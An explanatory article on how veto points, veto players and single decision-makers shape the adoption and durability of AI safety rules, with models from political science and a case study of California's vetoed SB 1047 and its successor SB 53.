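# Veto points and single decision-makers in AI safety governance

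## What are a veto point and a single decision-maker, and what counts as failure?

AI safety measures are laws, government orders, agency tasks and company policies meant to reduce serious harm from AI systems. Someone has to adopt each measure, and usually someone can stop it beforehand or cancel it afterwards. Political scientists have long studied how many such people there are and what positions they hold. The classic studies deal with health insurance, pensions and royal debt, but their terms apply to AI with little change.

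Two American measures show how one person can block or undo rules on AI safety. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which both houses of the state legislature had passed. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, overseen by a new state board. The other measure, Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, needed only the president's signature, because an executive order is a written directive that a president or governor gives to the executive branch. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The formal notice to Congress, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), followed eight weeks later.

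### Veto points and veto players

The idea of a veto point comes from the political scientist Ellen Immergut's *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990). She asked why doctors had blocked national health insurance in some European countries but not in others. In 1929 Sweden, France and Switzerland only subsidised voluntary insurance. By 1970 Swiss reformers had still failed to pass a national scheme, France had one along with controls on doctors' fees, and Sweden had gone further by putting its hospital doctors on salary. Leading private practitioners objected in all three countries. The doctors' resources do not explain the different outcomes, because Swedish doctors lost the most even though they were the scarcest of the three professions and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association.

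The countries differed in the stages a proposal had to pass through. Immergut treated each political system as a series of arenas (cabinet, parliament, electorate) and asked which of them had the votes to overturn the previous arena's decision. A Swedish cabinet with a disciplined majority in both houses could make decisions with little risk of being overruled. French cabinets of the Fourth Republic lacked stable majorities, so parliament could undo their work. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already approved. A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a measure from passing.

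*Political Arenas*, a discussion paper by Immergut (1990), compares a veto point to a battery, which has power only when its two poles differ in charge. If one disciplined party controls two successive arenas, the arenas do not differ and there is no veto point to exploit. An election can therefore create or remove a veto point without any change to the constitution.

George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, looked at actors instead of stages. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. The US president, the House and the Senate are veto players under the constitution. The parties in a European coalition government are also veto players, but for political rather than constitutional reasons.

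Immergut (2010), in *Political Institutions*, described veto points as essentially Tsebelis's institutional veto players seen from a different angle. The difference matters mostly for people who have no formal vote, because a veto point blocks nothing unless opponents use it. In the California case, the governor was the veto player and the governor's desk was the veto point. The Silicon Valley companies that opposed the bill were neither, so they needed someone at a veto point to take their side. Not every opposition manages to use the veto points available to it. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), a comparison of health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, attributes that ability to how settled the party system is.

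A single decision-maker is one person or one small body that can adopt, block or cancel a measure without anyone else's agreement. The category partly overlaps with "veto player". A governor deciding whether to sign a bill is a single decision-maker only for blocking it, since no governor can pass a statute alone. A president can issue or cancel an executive order alone. A company board of half a dozen directors also counts if nobody outside the board has to agree, even though the directors vote among themselves. The economist Raaj Sah (1991) argued in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that concentrated authority makes both very good and very bad results more likely, because results depend heavily on the ability of a few people.

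### Joint consent and independent authority

Several actors can share authority over a decision in two ways. Under joint consent, all of them must agree before anything changes, as with a bank account that pays out only on both holders' signatures. Under independent authority, each can act without the others. For example, if a school accepts either parent's signature on a permission form for a trip, the child can go even if one parent is reluctant.

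Sharing a decision among more people can lead to opposite errors, depending on how many of them must approve. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz modelled fallible managers who choose among good and bad projects. The organisation rejects more good projects when every manager must approve, while it accepts more bad ones when any one of them can. Advice to "spread authority more widely" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether everyone must approve or any one person can.

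A US federal statute normally requires joint consent from the House, the Senate and the president. The fifty state legislatures have independent authority, since each can pass an AI law whatever the others do, unless federal law displaces it. Real systems nest one arrangement inside the other, because a bill within each state still needs the consent of the governor and both chambers, or the single chamber in Nebraska.

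Some American courts use statistical tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Tony Rost, 2026) finds both a benefit and a drawback of independent authority in how these tools are governed. States decide separately whether to adopt them, so no single failure can compromise the whole country. But no body monitors the tools across states, and jurisdictions do not share data on how well the tools perform.

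The label also depends on which action is in question. Suppose that each of five executives at an AI company can halt the release of a new model. Each then has independent authority to halt, but releasing the model needs their joint consent. If all five are fallible, the company will tend to hold back some safe models. If the rule instead let any one of the same five executives approve a release, the company would tend to release some dangerous models.

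Adopting a measure and cancelling it are separate actions, and the requirements for each may differ. One signature is enough to issue or revoke an executive order. A statute ordinarily requires joint consent to enact or repeal, so it is harder both to adopt and to cancel than an executive order.

### Adoption, strength and durability

Whether a measure "succeeded" can mean that it passed, that it was strong when it passed, or that it lasted. A French example from Immergut's *Political Arenas* shows that a reform can pass without being strong or lasting. In 1958 France put many hospital doctors on full-time salaries but let them keep private beds and private consultations as a transitional arrangement. France did not abolish this private practice until 1982, and by 1990 it had retracted the abolition. The reform was a success in 1958 if adoption is the only test, but it contained a large exception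 for 24 years, and the full version lasted less than a decade.

Durability means how long a measure stays in force, and at what strength, after the people who made it have left or changed their minds. The definition includes strength because measures can weaken without anyone repealing them. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which was meant to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. The act exempted some crucial programmes from the cuts, and Congress rewrote the schedule in 1987 (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997, *Institutional commitments and democracy*). The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

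A government may also have to weaken a policy to get it adopted. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) cites Giuliano Bonoli's comparison of European pension reforms, in which every country passed a reform, but governments that faced many veto points made more concessions. A count of laws passed would have shown no effect of veto points.

### Credible commitment

Durability depends partly on what people expect. Sánchez-Cuenca defines a commitment as credible when everyone expects that the person who makes it cannot go back on it. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Sánchez-Cuenca quotes, distinguished two difficulties for governments. A government can later break its own promise, and it cannot bind the next government. Both difficulties arise in AI policy. A company that publishes a safety framework (a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when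 it finds them) may be tempted to break it when a rival pulls ahead. A president who signs an order on AI has to worry that the next president will undo it.

The standard historical case is the English Crown's debt. The early Stuart kings raised most of their loans under threat and repaid them late. In December 1609 the Crown still owed £20,363 of the £111,891 it had borrowed in 1604–05, nominally for one year. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change its agreements, and government borrowing then grew more than tenfold in nine years. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) attributes this growth to that constraint, because lenders would trust a promise that the king could not change alone.

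The king's concern for his reputation was not enough to guarantee repayment. A borrower who wants to borrow again has good reason to repay, but North and Weingast point out that a ruler whose survival is at stake in a war cares much less about future loans, so he is most likely to break his promise when the pressure is greatest. An AI company that believes it is in a race for survival may be in a similar position.

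It also mattered whose consent the Crown needed. Parliament represented owners of wealth, who had an interest in the Crown keeping its word. David Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, made this a general objection to the argument: several veto points can improve credibility, but whether they do depends on the partisan interests in a society. If everyone whose consent is required would gain from breaking the promise, the additional veto points do not protect it.

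Sánchez-Cuenca also pointed out that the conditions that make a commitment hard to break make it hard to enter into. A constitutional clause that can only be changed by a two-thirds majority and a referendum is durable, but its sponsors have to meet similar requirements to get it adopted. In the extreme case, nobody could ever pass a perfectly credible commitment. How steep this trade-off is for AI safety measures is an empirical question, and most of the disagreement about spreading authority is about the answer.

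### Vetoes for and against safety

None of these terms implies that a veto is good or bad for safety. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) declined to rank institutions because whether people want a system that can change quickly depends on whether they dislike the status quo. Many veto players together preserve existing policy, whatever it is. In his example, they keep budget deficits high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland. By the same reasoning, veto points help to keep AI unregulated where no safety law exists, and they help to protect a safety law from repeal once it exists.

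A company can use the same power directly for caution, as when its board blocks the release of a model it considers dangerous. A single decision-maker may also be valuable in an emergency. Sah observed that coordination among many people almost always causes delay. This delay probably does more harm when conditions are changing fast.

People may disagree about whether a particular veto helped or harmed safety. Gavin Newsom defended his veto of an AI safety bill on safety grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered large, expensive models and left out smaller, specialised ones. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued in a press release that the veto left companies that aim to build extremely powerful technology with no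 binding restrictions from US policymakers.

### The test of failure

Because people disagree about whether such decisions were wise, a test of failure based on wisdom would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever applied it. Under a narrower test, an arrangement fails when the outcome depended on one actor's choice and no other body could correct that choice in time. An arrangement can therefore fail even when a veto was wise, because the good result still depended on one actor's judgement.

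The first condition is that a different choice by this actor would have changed the outcome if everyone else had behaved the same way. If a committee would have killed a bill anyway, the governor who had promised to veto it did not decide the outcome. Applying this test requires some knowledge of what the other actors wanted. Ganghof warns that an analyst who is flexible enough about actors' preferences, and about which groups count as separate actors, can use vetoes to explain almost any result. For instance, when the British government softened its pension plans, Bonoli explained the change by splitting the cabinet into several players. Ganghof offered the alternative explanation that ministers had simply learned more about the costs. The remedy is evidence about preferences that does not come from the decision itself, such as earlier votes or statements.

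The second condition concerns whether the decision is corrected in time. A legislature might override a veto or pass a new bill the next year, a court might strike down a cancellation, or another state might adopt the rule that the first one rejected. The time available for correction varies a great deal. A year's delay to a reporting requirement may do little harm, whereas a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, cannot recall the copies. Newsom's veto plainly meets the first condition, because the legislature had already agreed. Whether it meets the second depends on what California did afterwards.

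This test misses some failures. For example, a proposal may fail because six committees each wanted something different, without any one person deciding the outcome. That is a drawback of requiring joint consent, and it appears under adoption even though it doesn't count as a failure in any test of single decision-makers.

### Selection

Bills that fail quietly are also easy to overlook. A governor's veto comes with a date, a signed message and news coverage, while a bill that expires in committee often leaves little record. Reporters also have little reason to cover a rule that lasts for years without incident. Anyone who reasons from the famous cases will probably overestimate the harm that single decision-makers do and underestimate both how much joint consent obstructs and how many ordinary measures last.

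Political scientists call this selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by how they turned out. In the 1995 article, Tsebelis cites Barbara Geddes's work on the resulting bias and recommends studying as many of the relevant countries as possible. Immergut's study suggests a workable approach for smaller projects, which is to start from similar proposals and follow each one to its end, including those that failed, as in Switzerland. But some safety measures are never drafted because their likely sponsors foresee a veto, so even a larger sample of bills would miss them.

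## What does theory predict when more people must agree?

People who decide on a safety measure may want different things, or they may want the same thing and misjudge how to get it. Political scientists have mostly modelled differing goals, while some economists have modelled mistakes. Real decisions about AI involve both, but the models are easier to follow separately.

### Policy strictness on a line

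Suppose the strictness of AI safety rules is measured on a line that starts at 0 (no rules). Three veto players, such as a governor and two legislative chambers, have ideal points (the strictness each likes best) at 2, 6 and 9. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, assumes that each player prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. If no rules are in force, the player at 2 is 2 units from the status quo, so they will accept any policy less than 2 units from their ideal point, which is anything between 0 and 4. The player at 6 likewise accepts anything between 0 and 12, and the player at 9 anything between 0 and 18. Only policies between 0 and 4 suit all three, so a law can pass, but it will be weaker than the players at 6 and 9 want.

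How strict the law is within that range depends on who writes the bill. If the player at 9 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the offer will be just under 4. If the player at 2 writes the bill, the bill will be at 2. Tsebelis argues that this is why the US Congress has more influence over statutes than the president, who can only sign or veto the text Congress sends. A governor who waits for a finished bill is in much the same position.

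If bargaining produces a law at 3, the player at 2 will then accept only a change to between 1 and 3, and the player at 6 only a change to between 3 and 9. These ranges do not overlap, so the law stays where it is. The same is true of any policy between 2 and 9, because moving it in either direction takes it further from somebody's ideal point.

An election then replaces the player at 2 with someone at 0, who wants no rules at all. The newcomer would accept anything weaker than 3, but the player at 6 still wants something stricter, so policy stays at 3. If the newcomer were the single decision-maker, they would repeal the law. Timing matters, because if the player at 0 had held the veto from the start, no law would have passed.

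Requiring more people to agree on a statute protects its text better than its effect, and can leave more power with the one official who administers it. Tsebelis points out that a court can interpret a statute in any way that lies between the veto players' outermost ideal points, because at least one of them will prefer that reading to any proposed correction. He also expects agencies to have more freedom when legislation is difficult to pass. In the example, an official who enforces the law could let its effective strictness fall from 3 to 0 after the election, and the new player at 0 would block any bill to restore it.

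### Veto players who make no difference

A new veto player can make change harder only if their ideal point lies outside the range of the existing players' ideal points. When there are no rules, a fourth player at 5 would accept anything between 0 and 10, so the possible laws still run from 0 to 4. When the law is at 3, the existing players already block every change. The player at 6 was also redundant, because the players at 2 and 9 would have produced the same results alone. A new player at 1 would narrow the possible laws to between 0 and 2 when there are no rules.

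Tsebelis calls this absorption, and because of it, counting the signatures a measure needs can be misleading. Under President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, the right-wing majority in the French parliament tried to govern by ordinances that needed his signature. He refused to sign, so the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. If the president had come from the majority's own side, needing his signature would have made no practical difference. A disciplined party that controls every stage likewise counts as a single veto player, much as such control removes veto points in Immergut's account. American parties are less disciplined, so Tsebelis still counts three veto players in Washington, whose policy positions are closer at some times than at others.

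Voting rules inside each body also matter. The theory suggests that the United States should pass fewer major laws when different parties control Congress and the presidency, but David Mayhew's count of significant laws found no such drop. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, a Senate practice that lets a minority block a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to hold it. Major bills therefore usually need some support from the minority party, even when the other party controls both Congress and the presidency. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the finding, so Mayhew's count is a weak test of the theory.

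The European Union is a more direct case. Until the Single European Act took effect in 1987, each national government could in practice veto a proposal in the Council of Ministers. The act introduced qualified majority voting, and Tsebelis reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the EU completed its single market within five years. Governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably also wanted more legislation, so the new voting rule was probably only part of the cause.

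### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Extra approvals also matter when everyone has the same goal but makes mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) call a system a "hierarchy" when each level must approve a proposal before it passes to the next, and a "polyarchy" when each decision-maker can approve one independently.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the arithmetic for larger groups. If each of n people approves a proposal with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them approve with probability pⁿ. This is the chance that the proposal is adopted under joint consent, where everyone must approve. Under independent authority, one approval is enough, so the proposal fails only if everyone refuses, and the chance of adoption is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three people and p = 0.7, the probability of adoption is 0.34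 under joint consent and 0.97 under independent authority.

People with any judgement approve good proposals more often than bad ones. Imagine three officials who each approve 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones:

| Who must approve | Good proposals adopted | Bad proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|
| One official deciding alone | 80% | 30% |
| All three | 51% | 3% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 66% |
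| At least two of three | 90% | 22% |

The best rule depends on how good the proposals are. Sah and Stiglitz show that a majority is optimal when the two kinds of error are equally likely and a proposal picked at random is worth nothing on average. As the proposals get worse, the group should require more approvals. If good and bad proposals in the example are equally common, but a bad one does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, requiring all three approvals is the only arrangement in the table that does better than rejecting everything.

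This is a good argument for requiring unanimity before a company releases a model that could cause a catastrophe. It doesn't apply to adopting a safety rule unless a bad rule could do similar harm. Much of the disagreement about AI legislation is about whether it could.

How much delay extra approvals cause depends on whether people review a proposal in turn or at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy is slowest because each level waits for the one below, while committee members can all evaluate a proposal at once.

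Independent authority especially helps unfamiliar ideas, which reviewers often reject even when they are very good. Sah gives the example of Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's 1973 paper on pricing financial derivatives, which the *Review of Economics and Statistics* and the *Journal of Political Economy* both rejected before the latter eventually accepted it. Sah suspects that a profession with only one journal would lose more papers of this kind. An AI safety bill is probably unfamiliar to most legislators, and its sponsors have more chances if they can try several legislatures.

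### Adoption and survival over four terms

Legislators adopt a rule once, but it must then survive every later attempt at repeal. A numerical example shows how the two stages combine. It uses invented probabilities and rests on the assumption that actors decide independently of one another and afresh in each term.

Suppose a single decision-maker adopts a rule with probability 0.7, and in each of the next four terms the officeholder wants to repeal it with probability 0.3. Once adopted, the rule survives each term with probability 0.7 and all four with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240. The chance that it is adopted and still in force at the end is therefore 0.7 × 0.240 = 0.17.

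If three such actors must all consent to both adoption and repeal, the rule is adopted with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. In any given term, all three want repeal with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the rule stays in force through that term with probability 0.973 and through four terms with probability 0.973⁴ = 0.896. The probability that the rule is adopted and lasts four terms is 0.343 × 0.896 = 0.31.

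In the final case, each of the three adopts and repeals a rule of its own, as three states might. Each has a rule in force at the end with probability 0.168, the unrounded figure for the single decider. The probability that none does is (1 − 0.168)³ = 0.576, so the chance that at least one rule is in force is about 0.42.

If each actor supports adoption with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7, the same steps give:

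- one decider: 0.3 × 0.240 = 0.07
- three who must all consent: 0.3³ × 0.896 = 0.02
- at least one of three separate rules: 1 − (1 − 0.072)³ = 0.20

| Arrangement | Support for adoption 0.7 | Support for adoption 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Three must agree to adopt and to repeal | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Three separate rules, at least one survives | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Requiring joint consent gives nearly twice the result of a single decision-maker when support is high, but only a third of it when support is low. The two arrangements give the same result when each actor has a probability of about 0.52 of supporting adoption. Joint consent therefore helps a popular safety measure, but a controversial one will probably never pass under it.

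The comparison also depends on how long the rule has to last. With support at 0.7, the single decider does much better after one term (0.49 against 0.33) and slightly better after two. Joint consent does better only in the third. A single decider may therefore be the better choice for an emergency order that has to work for two years.

The 0.42 for separate rules, the highest of these figures, is the chance that a rule survives in at least one of the three jurisdictions. If the jurisdictions are the same size, the average share of people covered is 17%, the same as with one decider for everybody. The higher chance that a rule survives somewhere matters most if one surviving rule has effects elsewhere, for instance because companies find it simplest to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

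### When people vote alike

These figures depend heavily on the assumption, which Sah states for his committees, that one member's chance of a mistake does not depend on anyone else's. Politicians from one party often break this assumption because they share voters, donors and leaders. Directors of one company often vote alike too, probably because the same people chose them and they rely on the same briefings from management. Discussion may not help, since Sah notes that people who communicate can contaminate one another's information.

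Three actors who always vote together act as a single decider. In that case, the results for joint consent fall from 0.31 to 0.17 when support is high and rise from 0.02 to 0.07 when it is low. The chance that at least one of three separate rules survives also drops to the single decider's figure. This is the probabilistic version of Tsebelis's rule that a disciplined party counts only once.

Partial agreement is more realistic. Suppose the three vote as a bloc half the time and independently otherwise. With support at 0.7, they adopt the rule with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343 = 0.52. They repeal it in a given term with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.16, so it survives all four terms with probability 0.49. The probability that the rule is both adopted and survives is 0.26, roughly midway between the results for one decider and three independent ones.

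With support at 0.3, the result is 0.08, slightly better than either extreme. The bloc sometimes gets an unpopular rule adopted but is not always present to repeal it later.

Officeholders also tend to keep their opinions from one term to the next. If two people each serve two of the four terms, and neither changes their mind, there are only two chances of repeal. The single decider's result with high support then doubles to 0.34. Three actors with the same turnover reach only 0.32, so the advantage of joint consent disappears. Turnover may matter as much as the number of people who have to agree.

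### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each actor decide alone is useful for adopting good rules but dangerous when any of them could do something harmful. Suppose five developers could each release the same dangerous system, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The probability that all five hold back is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With ten developers, the chance is 65%.

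Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Everyone in their model cares about the common good, and people are as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it. But the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. In 1859 many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, who expected that a few would do little harm.

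In the model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50%. People are less likely to misjudge a more harmful action, but adding people always increases the risk that someone takes it.

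Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes create the same problem in reverse, because one person's mistake can block a good action. If each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had an independent 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good resolution, 41% of good resolutions would fail. Many actual vetoes reflect national interests, so this example shows only how often honest misjudgement alone could block good resolutions.

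One remedy is for people to be more cautious when others can also act. Each should ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had already decided against it. In one version of the model, each person should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54 when two people can act, or above 1 when four can. Sah similarly finds that each unit in a polyarchy should typically set a stricter standard than it would in a hierarchy.

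Another remedy is to let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, removes the group's bias. In the example with five developers, this would bring the risk back down from 41% to 10%. A majority vote would reduce it to below 1% if the developers' errors were independent, but would help little if they all relied on the same flawed safety test. Similar arithmetic applies to voting rules for halting a model.

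Rival companies may not accept any of these remedies. A vote among five developers fails if one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. The model also leaves out profit, which gives a developer a reason to release a system even when it expects the release to do the public more harm than good.

The main objection is that, historically, many people who defied their peers benefited the world, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access would presumably have opposed it. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some excess of unilateral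 action. For AI, a good average record is less conclusive than it seems, because one very large failure could outweigh many small benefits.

### Insulating an agency from later governments

The models so far take the number of veto players as given. Politicians who create an agency can anticipate later attempts to dismantle it and design it accordingly, as Terry Moe argued about the American bureaucracy. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes Moe's observation that the winners of a political fight do not own what they create, because it belongs to whoever holds authority next.

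The winners therefore try to insulate the agency. They can write its duties into detailed legislation, staff it with professionals who will defend their autonomy, restrict political oversight and give the courts a larger role. They do this by statute because a statute is hard to undo. Moe (2005) explains in *Power and Political Institutions* that creating an agency may take a strong coalition, but a weaker one, possibly with different members, can protect it afterwards because it only has to stop a bill at one veto point. The strategy works less well in a parliamentary system, where a new majority can usually pass whatever law it likes.

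The rigid procedures that insulate a programme from later opponents also restrict the agency and its supporters. For this reason, de Figueiredo argues that a group which expects to win most elections has little reason to insulate its programmes. When one side is much stronger, his model predicts that only the weaker side will do so. Moe's examples fit that pattern, since environmental and consumer groups seldom held power and had good reason to protect the gains from a rare victory.

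De Figueiredo also found that rivals can sometimes leave each other's programmes alone without any insulation, as long as each side does the same for the other. Suppose that both value next term's benefits at 90% of this term's. If they are equally likely to win each election, the truce holds when having both programmes in place is worth at least 55% of having only one's own. If one side wins 90% of the time, it will keep the truce only when having both is worth at least 91%, because it has little reason to fear retaliation. Close electoral competition can thus make programmes more durable, contrary to what Moe's argument would suggest.

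Sponsors who cannot pass a law alone face a further problem, because they need votes from people who dislike the agency. Both sides hampered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator of workplace safety. According to Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), labour groups burdened it with "awkward agency-forcing mechanisms" because they feared losing power, and business groups used the compromise to impose a fragmented organisation. De Figueiredo, summarising Moe, writes that such concessions ultimately crippled the agency. The reluctant player at 2 in the line model could only demand a weaker law, but in a real negotiation that player can instead accept a strict law and ask for an agency that will struggle to enforce it.

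## How did one governor's veto change AI safety law in California?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, SB 53. In September 2026 he asked state agencies how to require some of the safeguards he had rejected. Newsom has therefore acted both against and for AI safety requirements, so the case gives some idea of how much can depend on one governor's signature.

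### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. Few if any models had reached that size in 2024.

Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully and promptly, according to the summary in Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The shutdown requirement would have applied only to models that the company directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times reported, so it would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded.

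The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

Opponents talked a great deal about liability. The bill let the state attorney general sue a developer that broke its rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer owed these penalties only if it had broken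 the bill's rules, not merely because somebody had misused its model.

The bill would also have set up a Board of Frontier Models (frontier models are the most capable of their time). The governor and the legislature would have appointed its nine members, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. New regulations would have needed the board's approval before taking effect, according to the digest on Legiplex, a site that publishes legislation. SB 1047 would therefore have created another veto point, because a small board could have stopped the state from updating the rules.

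### The votes and the override rule

The bill passed the Senate, its first house, by 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate accepted it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Some press reports gave a lower Assembly count, probably because members can add their votes after the first tally, but the legislative tracker FastDemocracy also lists 48 votes in favour.

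Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the full membership of each house, which is 54 of 80 in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) gives the figure of 27 beside the vetoed bills it lists. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with three more votes than an override required, but its Assembly vote was six short. Sixteen Assembly seats recorded no vote, so an override was mathematically possible if six of those members had been willing to vote against the governor.

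An override was very unlikely. The legislature last overrode a governor around 1980, during Jerry Brown's first period in office. Most members in 2024 also belonged to Newsom's party, and their session had ended a month before the veto. CalMatters' *SB 1047* ends with consideration of the veto still pending and shows no override vote. The two-thirds rule matters even when nobody attempts an override, because a governor who expects none can treat a veto as final.

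### The arguments over the veto

Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" was part of a broader complaint that the bill sorted models by cost and computing power instead of by how people used them. In his veto message, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even for basic functions. He also wanted rules that could adapt quickly and were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

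Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He cited guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute as one sign that work was under way. Less than four months after the veto, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the institute's work.

Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, had campaigned against the bill. Fortune (2024) reported her view that it was well intended but would harm American innovation, and noted that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Li argued that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models, and that a mandatory shutdown switch would discourage programmers from building on openly shared models. The limit on the shutdown duty partly addressed her objection to the switch.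 Her objection about responsibility was harder to address, because a developer that publishes a model's weights has to judge in advance what strangers might do with them.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning. In a press release from his office, Senator Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the industry's voluntary promises were unenforceable. The two criticisms are compatible, because a law can cover too few models while asking too much of the ones it covers. But if the problem is that the bill leaves out small models, the obvious remedy is to add them.

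The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. This understates what the bill required, since it also included audits and a release ban, but it describes the law that Newsom signed a year later quite well.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom's objections overlapped with those of the opponents, and he asked Li to help lead the expert group that would advise on a replacement. The opponents may have pressured or persuaded him, or he may have already agreed with them. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he was willing to regulate the industry to some extent. But those bills dealt with narrower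 risks, so they are weak evidence of how he would have treated a broad safety law that the companies liked.

### From the expert report to SB 53

The expert group published a draft in March 2025. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) reported that the group advised lawmakers to make companies disclose risks, have an independent third party evaluate models, protect whistleblowers, and assess the need for a system to tell the government about harmful models. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed in June and drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations, the kind of grounding Newsom had complained SB 1047 lacked.

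The report also let Newsom influence the next bill while it was being written. By vetoing one bill and commissioning advice on the next, he could signal in advance what he would sign. Wiener had the report available when he wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
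| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Changed |
| Safety plan | Write it, publish it, follow it | Write it, publish it, follow it | Survived |
| Shutdown capability | Required | No requirement | Dropped |
| Reasonable care and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Required | No requirement | Dropped |
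| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No requirement | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Nine members | No board | Dropped |
| Checks on customers who rent large computing clusters | Required | No requirement | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Survived, mostly slower |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Reduced in most cases |
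| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Narrowed |
| CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster | Plan due by January 2026 | Plan due by January 2027 | Survived, a year later |
| Public report on each new frontier model | No requirement | Required | New |
| Summaries for the state of risks from models used inside the company | No requirement | Required | New |

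The duty to follow a published plan matters most for durability. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before the law, a company that ignored its framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty, although $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

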